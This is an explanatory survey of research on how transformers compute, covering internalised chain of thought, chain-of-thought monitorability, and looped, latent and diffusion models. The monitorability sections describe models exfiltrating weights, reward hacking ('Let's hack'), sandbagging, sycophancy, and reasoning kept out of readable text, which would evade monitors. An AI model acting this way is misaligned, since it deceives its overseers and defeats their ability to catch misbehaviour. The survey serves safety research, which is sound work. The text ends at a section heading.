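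A network can follow a sequence of steps and a shortcut in parallel, so finding the steps doesn't rule out the shortcut. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. But a direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

These examples are successes, but the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. Still, the addition result fits other work. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports research finding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many simple feature detectors, rather than one step-by-step algorithm.

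### Training the written steps away

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) took models that had learned to write out their steps and trained them to answer without writing any. For 12 × 34, a model first learned to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then deleted the written steps a little at a time, starting from the left, and kept training until the model gave the answer directly. This was simpler than an earlier method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which used a second model to imitate the hidden states of a model that wrote its steps.

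| Task and model | With written steps | Steps trained away | Trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Primary-school maths, GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Primary-school maths, Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, while the written steps for the multiplication task took up 246 tokens. Without them, the model was about 11 times faster. Training was fragile, and when two runs differed only in their random starting point, one could succeed and the other fail. Deng and colleagues list the loss of interpretable steps as a limitation, although they thought probes might recover some of them. Later that year, *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024) reported that models could learn to skip some steps on three tasks without losing accuracy.

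Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a network that Deng's method had trained to multiply four-digit numbers. It had two layers and got every answer right, while the same network trained directly got less than 1% right. Each digit of the answer depends on a column total. For 12 × 34, the totals are:

- Units: 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8.
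- Tens: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0, with 1 to carry.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the digit is 4.

In the first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. The second layer fetched the pairs needed for the current column. A linear probe could predict the column totals, including carries, much more accurately from this network than from the one trained directly. Bai and colleagues also trained a network without written steps but with the extra task of predicting these totals, and it learned to multiply perfectly.

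The network therefore still contained a familiar intermediate value, but not one it had learned to write. The written steps multiplied the first number by each digit of the second in turn, while the network gathered digit pairs by column, so the deleted text would have been a poor guide to the method that replaced it. Bai and colleagues call their account of the network partial.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of training affects generalisation. They trained transformers to simulate semiautomata, then gradually removed the written states. As they removed more states, accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution. They conclude that the process can replace a step-by-step method with the kind of shortcut that Liu and colleagues described.

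With the same number of parameters, wide networks absorbed the steps more reliably than deep ones. This is evidence against the assumption that each written step moves into its own layer. Counters with a prime number of states were the hardest to absorb. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect this is because other counters can be split into smaller ones. For example, a counter with 6 states can be split into two that track remainders after division by 2 and by 3, but a counter with 7 states can't be split this way.

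The result can be more orderly in a simplified setting, such as the theoretical model in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), where each layer computes one level of the parity tree.

### A shorter path with fewer landmarks

The computation behind a single answer can be much shorter to trace when it runs in parallel. Once its written steps were removed, GPT-2 Small could begin its answer to a nine-digit multiplication after a single forward pass. Its opaque serial depth was still that of one forward pass, but all the computation it used to spread across readable tokens now had to happen in hidden passes.

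Recovering the algorithm is harder because the analyst has to find every route and work out how the routes combine. It helps to know which values to look for. Li and colleagues could recognise the combining method because they had worked out beforehand which internal values each candidate method would produce.

A method that uses fewer layers can still be reliable. Combining neighbouring stretches is exact, but if each layer doubles the stretch, a 12-layer network can cover at most 2¹² = 4,096 inputs, while a loop can keep going. Counting has a different weakness, because the network must also convert every possible count into the right answer. To verify a parity shortcut for strings of 100 digits, an analyst must show that the count is always exact and then check 101 possible counts. The loop's rule has only four cases, which cover strings of any length.

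## Steps written as text: chain of thought and model size

Deng and colleagues trained a model to work without writing out its steps, but a fixed number of layers can replace only so many written steps. When a task needs more serial computation than the layers can do, a standard transformer has to write intermediate results as text, which a person or another AI system can read. Smaller models do less computation per token, so they generally have to write more. Comparing a small model that writes a lot with a large one that writes little is the most direct test so far of many simple steps against few complex ones.

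### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Information can get from a transformer's top layer back to its first layer only as a written token. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked out how much writing tokens adds to the range of problems a transformer can solve. They studied transformers with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows at most polynomially with the input length n.

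Without written steps, the answer depends on how many bits the model uses for each number:

- With a fixed number of bits, the model can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve these problems using AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. Parity is outside AC⁰.
- If the number of bits grows with log n, the limit is the larger class TC⁰. Its circuits also have majority gates, which return 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting possible, so parity is in TC⁰.

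A transformer that computes parity by counting the ones therefore needs enough precision to hold the count exactly.

Written steps remove these limits. A transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, even if its precision is fixed and its width grows only with log n. In the proof, each written token is the value of one gate. The vector that marks the token's position also stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches those two values and the MLP combines them. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, the first gate computes NOT of the first input, and the second gate computes AND of the second input and the first gate's result. The model writes 1 for the first gate and then 1 for the second. The circuit can be as deep as we like, because the model feeds each written value back into its bottom layer.

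A very short chain of thought doesn't help in this sense. Ten binary tokens allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. For 1,000 binary tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ chains. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a number of steps proportional to log n leaves the model in the same class as no steps at all. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves a similar result and shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if its width grows polynomially. But with polynomially many steps, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

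For many tasks, the claim that a model needs written steps rests on an unproved assumption about complexity classes. One example is tracking rearrangements of five objects, which a fixed-depth transformer can do by writing one step per rearrangement. Another, from *Let Me Think!* (2025), is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on such tasks. Some learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write every intermediate result first. A third group had to predict the intermediate results during training but couldn't read them back as input, so it received the same information about the method without the extra serial computation. For five objects, only the models that wrote their steps did well, while the others mostly stayed near 20%, the accuracy of guessing, so the extra computation mattered and not just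 the extra training information. For running sums taken as remainders after division by 7, which a parallel method can handle, the third group also succeeded with few layers at moderate lengths.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a similar split on standard benchmarks, where written steps helped only on tasks it classes as inherently serial. Deciding which complexity class a question in ordinary language belongs to takes judgement, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

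The theorems describe what a model with suitable weights could do as inputs grow, and those weights may differ for every input length. The theorems don't predict which weights training will produce.

### Work that needs the text and work that doesn't

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by more than 40 authors from AI companies, universities and research organisations, bases a safety argument on this architectural point. It argues that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require long planning. Such planning requires a working memory for intermediate results, and a transformer's only working memory for long serial work is the text it writes. Someone who reads that text could therefore catch the planning.

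The argument also depends on people being able to understand what the model writes. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn language from human writing during pre-training.

They also distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. Models often write down reasoning that they could have done internally, and this text has exposed real misbehaviour, including models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But training can change this habit. If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

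Even when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part may be short enough for the model to do within its layers, without writing it down. Some dangerous actions may require little reasoning at all, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more in one forward pass.

Researchers can measure when a given model begins to need written steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open models a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and each instruction in a list swaps the contents of two boxes. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds about 4% of the time. The models could write the arrangement after every swap in some runs but had to answer immediately in others.

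A third kind of run tested whether the answer depended on the text. Starting from ABCD, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives BACD, and swapping boxes 2 and 3 then gives BCAD. Suppose we replace BCAD in the model's text with DCAB and let the model continue with a swap of boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the text will answer DCBA, while one that has kept track of the order internally could still give the correct answer, BCDA.

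The table shows results for the post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rest of the text and the answer followed from the altered arrangement.

| Parameters | Correct without text, 2 swaps | Correct without text, 4 or more swaps | Correct with text, 24 swaps | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
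| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 45% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 85% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 69% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | over 99% | over 99% |

The larger models could often do two swaps internally, but none could do four. So on this task, the answer depended more on the text as models grew. Part of the reason is that a model must be able to track the boxes before it can follow an altered arrangement, and the two abilities rose almost together across all 25 models. But the trend remained when Xin counted only the problems on which a model's own steps had been correct up to the altered one. Models returned to the true arrangement in at most 6% of runs.

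This single-author preprint covers one artificial task and models of at most 14 billion parameters, with Qwen3's long reasoning mode switched off. A model that follows an altered step may still be doing relevant computation in parallel inside its layers. If larger models learn to do four or eight swaps internally, the same test could show them relying less on the text.

### Faithfulness and model size

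Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Researchers have mostly tested two parts of it: whether the answer depends on the written steps, and whether the text discloses what influenced the answer.

Early evidence on the first part suggested that larger models were worse. As Xin recounts, in 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. They found that on many tasks larger models depended less on the text. In 2024 Bentham and colleagues repeated the work with three families of models. Small models often favoured a particular answer choice whatever the question, which had made them look unfaithful. Once they corrected for this, small models looked much more faithful and the measure closely tracked accuracy, so it was unclear whether the measure reflected faithfulness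 or capability.

The box puzzle suggests how the 2023 result and the newer result can both be right. When a large model can answer a question directly, its answer stays the same even if the text is corrupted. When the task is too hard to do internally, the model has to use what it wrote, and a more capable model does so more consistently. A result about size and faithfulness therefore means little unless we know how hard the task was for each model.

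The effect of an error also depends on its type. Xin cites a 2026 study of 13 models in which the larger ones lost much less accuracy when researchers inserted errors into mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic error usually contradicts numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can redo the calculation. To recover from a false arrangement of the boxes, the model would have to ignore the written arrangement and redo every earlier swap. In another 2026 study, researchers corrupted one step at a time and found that corrupting late steps had little effect on the model's confidence in its answer. The model may already have settled on an answer by then, and a reader who gives every sentence equal weight would misjudge which ones mattered.

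Size seems to matter less for whether a model discloses what influenced its answer. A study of twelve open models added hints to the questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. Training method and model family predicted the results better than the number of parameters did. A model can therefore depend closely on its written steps and still leave out why it took them.

### Measuring what a monitor can predict

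A safety team may not need complete faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while writing out a long multiplication. Its text leaves out part of the computation, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. The researchers focus on monitorability instead of complete faithfulness. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from the material the monitor sees.

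Monitoring can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't extract it. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* derives both conditions formally. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types:

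- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and test whether the monitor can predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

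The main score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use the same score and write it as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

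The score does not depend on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve misbehaviour and both rates are 90%, which gives a respectable score of 0.81. The monitor would catch 90 of the 100 bad runs but also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again uses few resources.

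Intervention evaluations need to account for hinted answers that the model might have given anyway. If a model gives the hinted answer 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, about half of the hinted answers it gives with the hint are due to the hint ((0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5), although nobody can tell which half. Guan and colleagues include this ratio in the score.

They later found a flaw in how they chose problems to score. Their original rule kept any problem on which the hint appeared to have a positive effect. With 30 runs per condition, a hint that has no effect will appear by chance to have a positive one on about half of the problems. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the rest to calculate the score. The correction removed one earlier result. In an evaluation of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately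 performs below its ability, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, but the new method left too few valid problems at that stage to report a score.

### A smaller model that reasons longer

OpenAI found that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Models also tended to be more monitorable when they reasoned for longer. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user.

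To study model size, OpenAI trained a series of models with pre-training compute spanning two orders of magnitude. The larger models were both deeper and wider, so they did more computation for each token. OpenAI then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes, and measured its capability as the average pass rate on three benchmarks in the same subjects. They could then compare the monitorability of different models at the same capability.

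There were reasons to expect either result. A large model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers, which should make it harder to monitor. But a small model may be worse at using its chain of thought, as the smallest Qwen3 model was in the box puzzle.

The smaller models were generally more monitorable at comparable capability. A developer could therefore replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort, though the smaller model would need more computation to produce its answer. A developer with extra computation available could either let the large model reason for longer or run a smaller model that writes much more. The smaller model would be slightly less capable but far more monitorable.

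OpenAI calls this drawback the monitorability tax. A developer can either use more computation to match the larger model's capability or accept a slightly weaker result. Suppose the smaller model has one tenth as many parameters as the larger one and needs 30 times as many tokens to match it. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model uses about three times as much computation in total. It may also take longer to answer, because it has to write the tokens one after another. OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison.

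This study comes closest, of those available, to the fair comparison described at the start. It compares many passes through a smaller network with fewer passes through a larger one, at roughly equal capability. Its result favours more, simpler steps for detecting misbehaviour.

The evidence has limits. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so the medium-sized model's departure from the trend may just reflect variation between training runs. The capability benchmarks closely resembled the training problems, so two models with similar scores might perform differently on unfamiliar problems. The comparison also predates the correction to the scoring method.

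### Control over the chain of thought

Monitoring is less reliable if a model can deliberately shape its reasoning text to suit its reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested a harmless version of this ability by giving 13 reasoning models ordinary problems with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often continued to break the instruction after noting in their reasoning that they were doing so.

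Two of the trends favour smaller models that reason for longer. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Control also fell with more reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. So a smaller model that reasons for longer seems to have less control, as well as being easier to monitor.

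It is less clear how much these instructions reveal about a model that is trying to hide something. OpenAI describes them as a practical substitute for an ideal test, which would need a model that pursued harmful goals without being told to. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found across twelve models that control over adding or restyling text tended to go with higher monitorability, while control over leaving information out was often associated with lower monitorability. A change in the average over all kinds of instruction could therefore be of little use to a safety team.

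### More text or simpler steps

The small model in OpenAI's comparison does less work per token than the large one, but it also produces more text for the monitor to read. If the extra text explains the result, the experiment provides little evidence about whether simple steps are easier to analyse.

Extra text helps monitoring even when the steps behind the answer get no simpler. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and showed the monitor the reasoning behind their replies. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The original computation had already finished, so the follow-up can't have changed its steps. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies.

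Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Engels and colleagues ran OpenAI's public evaluations on DiffusionGemma and an ordinary Gemma model. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every evaluation but was about as monitorable. (The comparison doesn't cover outcome-property tests, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public one.) Xiong and colleagues trained two open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and found that allowing longer reasoning during training could improve performance while limiting gains in monitorability. Their models were also less monitorable on harder problems, which usually require more reasoning.

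To separate the two explanations, researchers could show the monitor equal amounts of text from a small model and a large one. Cutting the small model's text to length would remove some of its steps, so they would also need to try different ways of choosing what to keep. The cause may not matter much to a safety team that only wants to catch misbehaviour, since longer reasoning from a smaller model helps either way. It matters more to someone deciding whether to build models with simpler steps or just prompt existing ones for longer explanations.

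Most of the direct evidence also comes from one developer, OpenAI, which built the series of models, designed the evaluations and ran the comparison. It also tested three models from other developers, but those don't form a series that varies only in size. An intervention evaluation includes only problems where the hint affects the model being tested, so two models' scores can be based on different sets of problems. Outside evidence is consistent with part of the result. Xin reports that on a separate benchmark, MonitorBench, more capable models were generally less monitorable, but monitorability was higher when the deciding factors shaped the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. Repeating OpenAI's comparison on leading models would require access that outsiders lack. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and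 Google DeepMind publishes the full set of indicators that the paper recommends.

A high score also doesn't mean that the text describes the computation. Xiong and colleagues found that as monitorability rose during reinforcement learning, their models attended more to the question and produced a narrower range of responses, but the answer did not come to depend more strongly on the reasoning text. If a hint in the question influences both the text and the answer, a monitor can read about the hint in the text and correctly predict the answer, even if the text played little part in producing it. Monitorability didn't simply rise with capability either. Training on science problems alone made the larger model slightly less monitorable on science problems, whereas training that included instruction-following practice gave some of the largest gains.

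Process evaluations come closest to recovering an algorithm, because the monitor has to identify the steps of a solution. But identifying the theorem a model used doesn't show how the model chose it or how its layers carried out each step. A monitor could have used Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying a 1 to predict the right answer to 36 + 59, but the description didn't show how the model had added the numbers.

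## Steps passed on as vectors: looped, latent and diffusion language models

The monitors in OpenAI's comparison could follow the smaller models because those models passed on their intermediate results as text. A language model can also repeat a computation and pass on vectors instead. The analyst may then have only one block of layers to explain, but can't read the state between steps directly. Examples include looped transformers, text diffusion models, and models that feed their own hidden vectors back in as input. Researchers have been much more successful at reading the intermediate states of some of these models than others.

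### Looping a block before each token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens of text. To produce one token, it works as follows:

1. Two layers, called the prelude, turn the text so far into vectors, written e.
2. The model fills its state, s₀, with random numbers.
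3. A block of four layers combines e with the current state to produce a new one, s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), and repeats this r times.
4. Two last layers, called the coda, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

The block receives e on every loop because otherwise the result would depend on the random starting state. For example, under the one-number rule s → 0.5s + 0.5e with e = 6, a state that starts at 0 becomes 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and keeps approaching 6, as it would from any other start. Without e in the rule, nothing would move the state towards an answer that fits the text.

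Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that users could choose the number after training. Extra loops improved the model's results on reasoning benchmarks, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would need. Results on easier tasks stopped improving after fewer loops. The researchers hoped that vectors would capture kinds of reasoning hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. If they do, those vectors are unlikely to translate neatly into words.

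Loops also have practical drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop delays the next token, and that a standard cache must store separate vectors for each loop, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of loops.

### Reused layers against separate ones

The parity loop needed far less storage than the table, and looping layers can similarly reduce the storage a language model needs for some tasks. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared k layers looped L times with kL separate layers, which perform the same amount of computation. When the task was to add 32 three-digit numbers, one layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, 12 separate layers got 100%, and one layer run once got 0%. On symbolic maths problems, one layer looped eight times and eight separate layers both scored 73.2%.

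They then trained language models based on a 24-layer, one-billion-parameter design. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, later ran similar comparisons with a 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter design and different training text. The reasoning exercises in the table are short artificial tasks, such as finding the value of c after "a=3, b=8, c=a". Scores are percentages and aren't directly comparable between the two studies.

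| Baseline size | Layers | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 separate | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 1 billion | 12, looped twice | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 1 billion | 4, looped six times | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 1 billion | 4, run once | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 24 separate | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 12, looped twice | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
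| 1.7 billion | 4, looped six times | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, run once | 10.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Looped models match or beat the full-size model on nearly all the reasoning exercises, with a fraction of its layers. They do worse on questions that test memory for facts, because they have fewer weights to store facts in. The studies disagree about maths word problems, where looping 12 layers twice raised the score in the first study and cut it by three quarters in the second. Reused layers can therefore rival separate ones for some kinds of reasoning but not for language modelling as a whole, so we can't assume that a looped model and an ordinary one of equal depth are equally capable.

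Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can, in theory, reproduce T steps of a chain of thought in T loops. It could therefore carry out in its hidden state the reasoning steps that another model would write down.

### Cycles inside the loop

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether every loop does the same job in four looped models, including Huginn. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 maths word problems and, after each loop, measured how far the model's state was from its final state.

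In three of the four models, the state quickly settled. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

A settled loop can still pass through different vectors at different layers. Suppose one layer adds 3 to a number and the next halves the result. Starting from 3, the first layer always outputs 6 and the second always outputs 3, so the state is the same after every loop. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. They proved that as the state settles, each layer's attention pattern must settle too, and they saw this in the models.

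Blayney and colleagues also asked what the layers do in each loop. In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths tend to have different roles, such as moving information between tokens or refining the prediction of the next token. The researchers tracked the first role by measuring how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In most of the looped models, each loop went through a sequence of stages like that of an entire ordinary model. Ouro's loops resembled the full depth of Llama, a family of ordinary transformers, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start. Huginn was the exception and matched no known ordinary model. The researchers suspect this is because Huginn rescales its state at every layer.

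This makes a stable model easier to analyze, since an analyst can describe a layer's role once and apply the description to later loops. But a loop that goes through all the stages of an ordinary model isn't a simple step the way a single XOR is.

Stability also affects how far a description of a model can be trusted beyond the loops an analyst has studied. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a number, ρ, controlled how much of the old state carried over to the next loop. None ran for more than 16 loops in training. With ρ = 0.25, the layers' roles stayed almost the same up to 128 loops, and prediction quality held steady. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the roles drifted and the predictions got worse, so a description of that model at 16 loops would be wrong at 128.

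Blayney and colleagues say it's unclear whether settling into a fixed point helps reasoning or restricts it. Zhang and colleagues found the same difficulty in their small looped transformers, where they couldn't tell from the fixed point how the network had reached its answer.

Such cycles can also appear without shared weights. Kapl and colleagues also studied depth-grown models, which start training with few layers and gain more when developers copy layers in the middle. Each copy has its own weights, which can then diverge. In the depth-grown model they examined, attention's contribution to the state followed a four-layer cycle, as it did in the looped models. Later layers also mattered more in both types than in an ordinary model. Repeating a four-layer block in the middle of a grown model as much as doubled its accuracy at copying words, although the model had never looped in training.

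Despite the resemblance, swapping a single layer in the middle did much more damage to a model that looped all its layers than to the grown model. A looped model with separate layers at the beginning and end was about as robust as the grown one. Analysts therefore can't infer from the weights alone whether a model repeats a computation, and two models that repeat computations in the same pattern can still respond differently to interference.

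### Looking for intermediate answers in Huginn

Knowing what each layer does is far from knowing what a model is working out. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Huginn to answer problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 immediately, and looked for intermediate answers in its state as it solved them. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent in the state before the final answer, 7.

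They used two methods to translate the state into words. One was the logit lens. The other, which they call the coda lens, first passes the state through Huginn's own final layers. The two methods gave strikingly different results for the four layers of the block:

- With the logit lens, the first three layers mostly gave numbers. The fourth gave words such as "friendships" and "unity".
- With the coda lens, the fourth layer gave almost nothing but numbers, and the first two gave hardly any.

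The fourth layer's output goes both to the start of the next loop and to the coda, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model represents it differently. Someone who applied only the logit lens to the fourth layer would have concluded that the state was gibberish, even though the same vector contained digits related to the sum. Blayney and colleagues found a related effect in Ouro. Its state came to resemble a prediction by the end of each loop, then the early layers of the next loop turned it into something else.

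Lu and colleagues then chose the most readable layer for each method and examined 67 problems that Huginn had solved correctly. The intermediate result and the final answer both became more prominent within the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. The two usually swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was revising its answer, but there was no clear progression from the intermediate result to the final answer.

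This is weaker evidence about looped models than it first appears. Huginn got only 19% of the problems in this set right, so it may rarely have worked them out step by step. Lu and colleagues also caution that their tools might miss a subtler form of reasoning, and recommend activation patching as a next step. Sesodia and colleagues did find intermediate results appearing in order in small looped transformers they trained to follow links, but that task required several hops, and they trained probes to recognise each node.

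Huginn's scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, fit the view that it does little step-by-step reasoning in its state.

| Condition | Loops | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 4 | 3.1% |
| Immediate answer | 32 | 4.9% |
| Immediate answer | 256 | 4.6% |
| Written steps | 64 | 24.9% (38.1% with more lenient marking) |

Saunshi and colleagues proved that loops can replace written steps in a suitable model. But in the model discussed here, running eight times as many loops barely helped, while writing the steps out as text helped a great deal.

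### Feeding the last vector back as input

COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought" and developed at Meta, does some of its reasoning as a latent chain of thought, feeding its last vector back in without choosing a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this type of model as

h_t = F(x, e_1, ..., e_t)  
e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, F is the transformer, h_t is the vector it produces at its last position, and e_(t+1) is the next input. In COCONUT, g leaves the vector unchanged, so e_(t+1) is h_t. After K such steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

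By a rough count, a vector can hold far more information than a token. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits. Each of its vectors has 5,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 84,480 bits. A model won't use all of this capacity, but it has room to pass on several possibilities at once, whereas with text it would have to commit to one. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), COCONUT's developers describe this as a kind of breadth-first search, which explores many branches of a problem side by side.

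Training makes these vectors useful but doesn't make them readable. COCONUT starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces the written segments with vectors in stages. Deng and colleagues also deleted written steps in stages, but their model had to do the work of those steps within its existing layers, while COCONUT makes another pass through all its layers for each vector. A related method, CODI, uses a model's own written reasoning to teach it to reason in vectors. COCONUT's training sends gradients back through the vectors, which Redwood Research's rule for readable states doesn't allow.

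Developers can also keep such vectors closer to language. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) builds each new input from the last hidden vector and the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. This is meant to make the reasoning more stable, but it also ties each step to the vocabulary.

Interpretability tools have had some success with models that reason in vectors. Engels and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 that used the logit lens to read these models' intermediate steps, and found that activation patching changed the models' behaviour as expected. The patching result matters more, because only changing a vector can show whether the model uses it. If the logit lens translates a vector as "6" halfway through 2 × 3 + 1, that vector could be the value the model goes on to use or a by-product that later steps ignore.

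*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* gives this warning in its title. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) compares COCONUT's vectors directly with a written chain of thought by disturbing the vectors in some runs and the written tokens in others. *The Weight of Silence* questions the common view that the model consults the vectors as a scratchpad while reasoning, and its subtitle announces a causal case, in chess, for "weights over the scratchpad". Even a perfect translation of the vectors would explain little if they have little effect on the answer.

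### How DiffusionGemma revises a block of text

The most thorough study of vector states in a large model concerns DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's text diffusion model. It adapts the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in the Gemma 4 family, but works on a whole block of text at a time, called a canvas, with room for 256 tokens. Engels and colleagues describe the process:

1. The model reads the prompt once and fills the canvas with random tokens.
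2. It runs the whole canvas through its layers and calculates, for every position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Attention works in both directions, so later positions can influence earlier ones.
3. It draws a token for each position, keeps those at the positions where it is most certain and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It decides afresh at every step, so a token that it kept once can still change.
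4. It also calculates a self-conditioning vector for each position and passes it to the next step together with the canvas.

The model repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 48 times, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. For a longer answer, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

The self-conditioning vector is an average of the vectors that represent the tokens, weighted by probability:

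s_i = Σ_v p_i(v) E(v)

Here p_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and E(v) is the vector for that token. If the model gives "8" a probability of 70% and "9" a probability of 30%, the visible canvas may show only "8", but the next step also receives 0.7 E(8) + 0.3 E(9), which still contains information about "9".

### 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1 times

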